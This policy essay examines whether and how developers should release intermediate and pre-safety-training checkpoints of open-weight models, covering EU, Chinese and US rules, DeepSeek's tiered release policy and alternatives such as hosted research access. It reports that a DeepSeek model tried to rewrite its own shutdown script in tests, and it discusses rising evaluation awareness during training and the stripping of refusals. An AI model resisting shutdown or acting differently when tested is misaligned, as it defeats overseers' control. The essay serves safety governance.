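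Treating all the versions as one model brings the earlier checkpoint under the Act, but it also lets a developer argue that it has already assessed "the model" and has nothing more to do.

The EU's code of practice makes that argument harder to make. Developers can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, take account of how they release it, and update their report to the regulator if something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. If those reasons included the model's refusals, publishing a copy that doesn't refuse would seem to undermine them. But the code has no specific rule for earlier checkpoints, so developers have to work this out for themselves.

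The guidelines also leave most of the responsibility with the original developer. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### China

China's government has encouraged open-weight models while signalling that it may restrict the most capable ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes growing support for a tiered system, which was still a proposal in August 2026. Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, set out one version at a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court held in May. Under his version, developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities. More advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls,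 and technology central to national security would mostly stay closed.

Chen's tiers depend on how sensitive a technology is, but the outline leaves unclear whether officials would assess a base model separately from the assistant made from it. Another scholar, Huang Li, has proposed a test that would be easier to apply to a checkpoint. Huang wants a list of models whose weights developers may not publish, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. A checkpoint that still had such knowledge would be on the list even if the developer had removed that knowledge from the final model. But taken literally, the list would also ban many leading open models, because they can already find software vulnerabilities.

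Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. Webster adds that a new fear, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, wouldn't necessarily lead it to ban open releases. China's rules for generative AI already cover several stages, including training data, post-training and online services, so officials could require safeguards at one of those stages instead.

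Whether a rule protects earlier checkpoints would depend on which stage of training it covers. A rule on pretraining data would protect all of them, but if officials required only that the finished model refuse dangerous requests, a developer could comply and still publish an unprotected base model.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 would cover 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to letting people abroad use them through a website or app. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

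Publishing a final model doesn't clearly make its unpublished checkpoint "already public". If the final rules cover the model, its developer might need a licence to publish the checkpoint later. That requirement would at least prompt someone to look at the checkpoint separately, although a simplified procedure for open-source exports may not involve much scrutiny. Until the rules are final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

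### The United States

Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that the US government had no legal tool for controlling published weights. The closest it had come was a January 2025 export rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, so it would not have applied to a published checkpoint, with or without safety training. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

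Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had turned to banning open models from particular countries or labelling them by origin. Neither measure would treat a base model differently from a finished assistant.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, comes closer to addressing the question. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't directly address a checkpoint made before safety training, which is the model the developer went on to modify. A court might well treat the checkpoint as a new model. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold.

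### DeepSeek's release policy

Few laws directly cover the release of a checkpoint, so the decision depends mostly on the developer's own policy. DeepSeek has one of the most detailed policies for open weights. It said earlier, in *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, that it published all its model weights under the permissive MIT licence. In a 12-page policy summary posted on its website on 3 December 2026, it reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but set conditions for releasing the most capable models.

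The policy's status is unclear. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the document had disappeared from the company's website by the following day. The article relied on copies that other people had saved.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company places a model in one of three tiers for each area, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still face strict conditions because of its hacking ability.

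| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

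A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek has decided it must not reach. The company bases these lines on a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. In setting them, it considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what the model would enable them to do.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, reports that for the middle tier, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release and will consider releasing the model in stages. For each risk, the company records how severe and likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the model adds to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively. The cumulative figure could help keep many small increases in risk from adding up, if DeepSeek acts on it. The tiers get looser over time, because a better public model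 raises the bar for reaching L2.

DeepSeek requires a separate approval before it publishes a model's weights. Before giving that approval, it tests the model without service-level safeguards, such as filters that check requests and answers. These safeguards stay on DeepSeek's servers when someone downloads the model. ChinaTechNews reports that in Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

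This test is less demanding than it might seem, because it removes the filters around the model but leaves its safety training in place. People who download the model can undo both. The press accounts don't mention a further test in which DeepSeek tries to remove the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and teams such as safety, legal and product, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the people who test a model independent of those who manage its release. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish the full analysis behind a safety margin, according to ChinaTechNews.

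None of the press accounts mentions base models or other earlier checkpoints, although DeepSeek has published base models before.

### What approval of a final model can miss

According to 程, DeepSeek assigns a tier to each "candidate release". If the company treats a base model as a separate candidate, the policy covers it. If it treats the base model and the assistant as parts of one release, it could test only the assistant and publish both.

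Testing the final assistant wouldn't be enough to assess the risk of a pre-safety checkpoint. DeepSeek's evaluations cover what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The checkpoint might have nearly the same abilities as the assistant, but its tendencies could be quite different and it would lack the safeguards that come from safety training. The assistant's results on tendencies and safeguards could therefore be wrong for the checkpoint.

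When DeepSeek finds a risk unacceptable, its options include pausing the release, switching to a different version of the model and removing dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Any checkpoint saved before those capabilities were removed would still have them.

Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a biology test and the leading closed model scores 80. A developer that uses DeepSeek's tiers trains a model that scores 82, then removes much of its knowledge of dangerous biology. These scores are invented:

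| Version | Biology score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | 82 | L3 |
| Final model | 35 | L1 |

The final model (L1) needs only an ordinary assessment, while the checkpoint (L3) should need a documented safety margin. A developer that assessed only the final model and then published both would release the checkpoint under conditions meant for an L1 model.

This could soon become a practical problem. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open releases safer. If they do this late in training, their earlier checkpoints will be better at hacking than the models they publish.

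The gap matters less when safety training only taught the model to refuse. Suppose the final model scores 70 on the biology test and the developer publishes it under L2 conditions. It is now the strongest open model, so an earlier checkpoint that scores 69 falls into L1, even though it answers harmful requests that the final model refuses. Placing the checkpoint in L1 is reasonable if people can easily remove the final model's refusals, but too lenient if they can't.

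观察者网 reports that DeepSeek will assess its models during training as well as at deployment and major updates, so the company might already have test results for a checkpoint it later decides to publish. Those results wouldn't necessarily show whether the checkpoint is safe to publish. A developer testing a model in training usually wants to know whether training can safely continue, and if the results are bad, it can still add safeguards, which it can't do once the checkpoint is public.

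DeepSeek's future model cards may show whether it assesses base models separately. 程 reports that in each card the company will identify the model's version, confirm that it has assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results and give its reasons for the release. If DeepSeek publishes a base model whose card has only the assistant's results, outsiders will have good reason to suspect that nobody assessed the base model separately.

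## What can a developer do short of publishing everything?

A developer can share checkpoints without publishing every one. In its July 2026 post explaining the release of Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that it would widen access step by step and each time "choose the most open option the evidence supports". If it holds a model back, it can reconsider later, because the model may become less risky as defences improve.

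The company wrote this rule for finished models. The steps it suggests include monitored access through its own servers, fine-tuning on those servers, and early access for vetted defenders. It acknowledges that each step gives more people a chance to misuse the model. Earlier checkpoints are easier to restrict because their main users are researchers, many of whom need to run experiments on a checkpoint but don't need their own copy.

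### Leaving out the checkpoints closest to safety training

A developer can publish checkpoints from early pretraining along with the final model, and keep the ones in between private. This costs little more than storage and still allows most research on how models learn. The Allen Institute's article *Studying how models learn* describes researchers who restarted training from Olmo's pretraining checkpoints, inserted new facts roughly every 100 steps, and tracked how the model absorbed them. They used the early checkpoints most. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) also used only base-model checkpoints, including 37 from the first 36,000 steps of a small Olmo model. Its main experiments took about six hours of computing on Apple hardware.

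Selective publication would prevent research that follows a behaviour into post-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured bias in OLMo 2 models through pretraining, mid-training and post-training. A forum post, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, reports that about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the larger Olmo 3 model mentioned being tested. The researchers could trace the increase to particular points in training because the institute had published checkpoints throughout.

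A developer can withhold the last checkpoint before safety training, which keeps a ready-made helpful-only model from the public. This protection is weak if the developer publishes the base model, the post-training data and the code, because someone with enough computing power could repeat the post-training without the safety examples. Withholding that checkpoint also does little to support unlearning, because a published pretraining checkpoint may still contain knowledge that the developer removed later.

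The Swiss Apertus project comes closest to this approach, though its developers don't seem to have left out the post-training steps for safety reasons.

### Publishing every stage of a small model

A developer can also train a small model with the same recipe as its large one, then publish every stage of the small model but only the final version of the large one. *Position* (2025) argues that governments should require leading labs to release small "analog" models of this kind. Alibaba's release of Qwen 3 was partly similar, because it left out the base models for two of the largest sizes.

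The value of this option depends on whether findings carry over to larger models. *Position* cites an experiment in which researchers found steering vectors in models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights and converted them for use in much larger ones. Steering vectors are patterns added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Across seven kinds of behaviour, including refusal and flattery, the converted vectors usually came within 5% to 10% of the success of vectors made for the large model.

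Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations to detect things such as harmful requests. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families and measured how often a probe ranked a pair of examples, one of each kind, in the wrong order. The lowest error a probe could reach followed a power law:

error = a × N⁻ᵇ

where N is the number of weights in the model, and a and b are constants that depend on the task, the model family and the type of probe. Under such a law, each doubling of N cuts the error by the same proportion. If it were 0.20 at 1 billion weights and 0.16 at 2 billion, it would be about 0.13 at 4 billion. When the researchers fitted their laws to the smallest models in a family, they predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

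That is encouraging for probes, but the prediction was only from one model size to the next. If a developer published the stages of an 8-billion-weight model to help people understand a trillion-weight one, they would have to extrapolate much further. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, models do no better than chance until they are trained with a lot of computing power. A small model that still scores at chance would show nothing about how the ability develops.

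Findings about evaluation awareness can apply only partly to models of other sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights and found that evaluation awareness varied predictably with size. But Heidari and colleagues saw the late rise in remarks about tests only in the larger Olmo 3 model.

Outsiders can't tell from small models alone which findings will hold in larger ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-weight model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But it cites many failures, especially when the training recipes differed, and concludes that someone has to check at the larger scale. The developer could do this by running outsiders' tests on its private checkpoints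 and publishing the scores, which would have been enough to reveal the late rise in the larger Olmo 3.

The developer has to pay for an extra training run, though it costs much less than the large model's. The small model has to go through the same stages as the large one, so a model trained mainly to reproduce the large model's answers would be a poor substitute. The security risk is low, because a small model contains less knowledge and the difference between its weights before and after safety training can't be applied directly to the large model. If steering vectors transfer between model sizes, some that weaken refusals may transfer too, but people can already find those in the final open-weight model.

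### Waiting until the checkpoint is unremarkable

A developer can also delay publishing a checkpoint until stronger open models make the checkpoint less attractive to misuse. In the earlier invented example, a checkpoint from before unlearning scored 0.59 on dangerous capability, while the best public model scored 0.49. Once someone publishes a model that scores 0.60, releasing the checkpoint would no longer increase the dangerous capability available to the public by that measure.

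In 2019, OpenAI similarly withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse before publishing it later that year, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

The wait may be short. Casper said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the state of the field in 2025, that a new open-weight model had topped the leaderboards every few weeks that year. Researchers can eventually do all the research, but they may finish an audit of the current model only after its users have moved to the next one.

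Waiting doesn't help with every risk. Private messages that a model memorised remain private however good other models become. And if most developers start filtering dangerous biology out of their training data, stronger open models may never have the knowledge that an old checkpoint still has. A developer who waits is also judging the checkpoint against a baseline that rises as other models improve, so it should set an absolute limit as well.

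A delay can easily become permanent if nobody is responsible for ending it. The developer could avoid this by announcing what would trigger publication and promising to keep the checkpoint until then.

### Giving vetted researchers the weights

Researchers who receive the weights under a legal agreement can do almost everything they could do with a public checkpoint, including further training. Others can't check the results unless they also get access. The developer has to screen applicants, and the researchers need enough hardware to run the model.

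In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. Within days, the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to a letter two US senators sent to Meta (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). CyberScoop reports that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan and spread quickly.

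The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who have a copy. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking the checkpoint (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five recipients and 64% with 50. A small programme can therefore be reasonably secure, but a developer running a large one should plan for the checkpoint to become public. Marking each copy could help the developer identify who leaked it, but wouldn't undo the leak.

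Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined outside access to closed models for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The Compare the Cloud article *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* explains that evaluators may keep access indefinitely after they stop needing it, because the field has no standard way to monitor or revoke it. RUSI's summary of the same title recommends limiting access to a fixed period. A developer can easily enforce that limit on a server account, but can only ask researchers who have downloaded the weights to delete them.

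Sharing a checkpoint under a signed agreement makes most sense when a leak would be unwelcome but tolerable. If a leaked checkpoint could contribute to a disaster, the agreement isn't enough protection.

### Letting researchers experiment on hosted checkpoints

The senators also asked Meta whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own systems. Ordinary hosted access, in which a researcher sends prompts and reads answers, is too limited for much of the research on checkpoints. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, analysed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on models' internals relied solely on ordinary hosted access.

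Bucknall and Trager recommend "research APIs", services that let approved researchers do more than ordinary customers can. Researchers could see the probability of each possible token, fine-tune models, return to old versions, and compare related models that had different amounts of training. Bucknall and Trager also list "training snapshots", copies of the model from different stages of training, as a useful kind of access.

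Researchers also need to know exactly which model they are using. Bucknall and Trager describe someone who attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned from several credible sources that the developer hadn't trained it that way. A host that offers several checkpoints should therefore state what training each has had.

They left access to models' internals out of their proposed service because the information was sensitive and the research methods were immature. A system now exists that can provide this access. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes software and a shared computing service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), for experiments on large models. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF.

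A researcher writes code that specifies which activations to read or change. The software turns the code into a description of the experiment and sends it to NDIF. NDIF runs the experiment on a model it has already loaded and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. Several people can use one copy of the model at once, because each person's changes apply only to their own experiment. Researchers can also calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the model's weights would affect its output, and run some kinds of training.

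Researchers can't access the weights directly and can use a model only if its developer has authorised them. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists a Llama model with 405 billion weights among those available, and NDIF offers to load others on request, "including checkpoints". So the basic technology for this option already works for open-weight models. NDIF's code is public, so a developer with private checkpoints could run its own copy of the system. Anthropic has built a similar system for its own staff.

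Some researchers can also do more with a hosted model than with a download, because few universities have the hardware to run the largest models. Running one with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers on models' internals. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied only models that scored below 40% on a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, although much better open models were available. In their tests, using NDIF was faster than loading and running a model locally for models with about 3 billion weights or more.

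With hosted access, the developer or a public funder has to pay for the computing. Long training runs may be too expensive to offer, so hosted access is a poor substitute for weights in work such as Tice and colleagues' experiments on pretraining.

Hosted weights can also leak through the results returned to researchers. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately reconstruct the weights. A matrix with m columns is determined by its outputs for m linearly independent inputs, so a host that returned unlimited raw outputs would eventually reveal the matrix. The host therefore needs to limit how much raw data each researcher can take.

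A hosted helpful-only checkpoint also answers harmful questions, but the host can record requests and close accounts. Many experiments need only numerical results, so the host could restrict long written answers on dangerous subjects without blocking most of the research.

### Partial releases

Casper and colleagues describe several technical methods that fall between hosting and publication. A developer could use them as steps towards an open release, but each has serious problems.

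In a split deployment, users download part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this gets as the model or the hidden part grows. The two parts also have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model. If the split model is an earlier checkpoint, the final model's public weights would also give an attacker a good first guess at the hidden ones.

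Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, which many researchers don't have. It would also be hard to maintain a system of approved hardware while people keep modifying and sharing models. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a model while the weights stay encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than a large assistant has.

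For now, ordinary hosting is a better choice for private checkpoints than any of these, because the developer doesn't have to protect something that is partly in an attacker's hands.

### Adding safeguards before the first published checkpoint

The developer can also make the checkpoints less sensitive. If it filters dangerous knowledge out of the data before pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did, no checkpoint has that knowledge. It can add documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, which helped in Tice and colleagues' small models. It could then publish all its checkpoints while relying less on a late round of safety training.

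This still lets researchers study every stage, but they cannot see the effect of the early safeguards without an unprotected model for comparison. A small unfiltered model could often serve that purpose at low risk.

Filtering training data takes little computing power but is difficult to get right. Casper and colleagues report that removing the data for an entire field of science has worked better than removing a niche topic. Filters have to work in many languages, and a developer may not notice a mistake until the end of a long training run, when fixing it could mean starting again. It is also unclear whether a developer can filter out hacking skills without losing the closely related knowledge that defenders need. And a base model trained on filtered data may still comply with harmful requests, so early safeguards reduce but don't eliminate the need to withhold checkpoints.

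### Who decides which researchers get access?

Vetting and hosting both let someone turn researchers away. A developer could favour famous universities, or people unlikely to embarrass it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports restricted access for researchers but asks how to keep it from entrenching inequalities between institutions. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns of a growing gap between what a lab's employees can use and what outside safety researchers can.

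Researchers have little legal recourse. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act set no minimum conditions for outside access, while the UK and US had only non-binding proposals. Governments can also reduce the number of critics. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that some outside evaluators have moved closer to national-security institutions to work alongside them.

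Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's research could decide who gets access, with more sensitive access reserved for the most trusted researchers. An outside organisation could run the whole process. They admit that any such system has to decide who counts as a researcher, and that an outside organisation could concentrate power in the leading companies. They add that researchers who receive confidential information might not be able to publish results that depend on it.

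A shared public service partly answers the complaint about inequality, because a researcher at a poor university can use a large model without buying hardware. But if the developer still approves each user, as developers can on NDIF, it can choose its critics. To prevent this, an independent board would need the power to overrule the developer, and researchers would need the right to publish unfavourable results after removing dangerous details or private data. The developer should also publish its criteria and the number of applications it rejects.

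Even if a board grants access to outside researchers, some good ones would be left out. A public checkpoint lets someone with no reputation find a problem that nobody on the board thought worth studying. Restricted access is therefore easier to defend when releasing the checkpoint would add a measurable risk and the developer has published everything that doesn't add one.

### Matching the options to research and risk

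The options work best in combination. For example, a developer could publish every stage of a small model and host the sensitive checkpoints of the large one. The table compares the options individually, as applied to the large model's checkpoints except where it mentions a small model.

| Option | Research on pretraining | Research on what safety training changed | Audit of the large model | Keeps a helpful-only model private? | Keeps removed knowledge private? |
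|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out checkpoints near safety training | Yes | Little | Partly | Yes, unless outsiders can repeat the post-training | No, if the model learned it in pretraining |
| Publish every stage of a small model only | Yes, at small scale | Yes, at small scale | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delay publication | Yes, later | Yes, later | Often too late | Until publication | Until publication |
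| Give vetted researchers the weights | For those approved | For those approved | For those approved | Until someone leaks it | Until someone leaks it |
| Host the checkpoints | Yes, except long training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the host is secure | Mostly, if the host also restricts answers |
| Add safeguards early, then publish | Yes | Only for safeguards added later | Yes | No | Yes, for knowledge filtered out before training |
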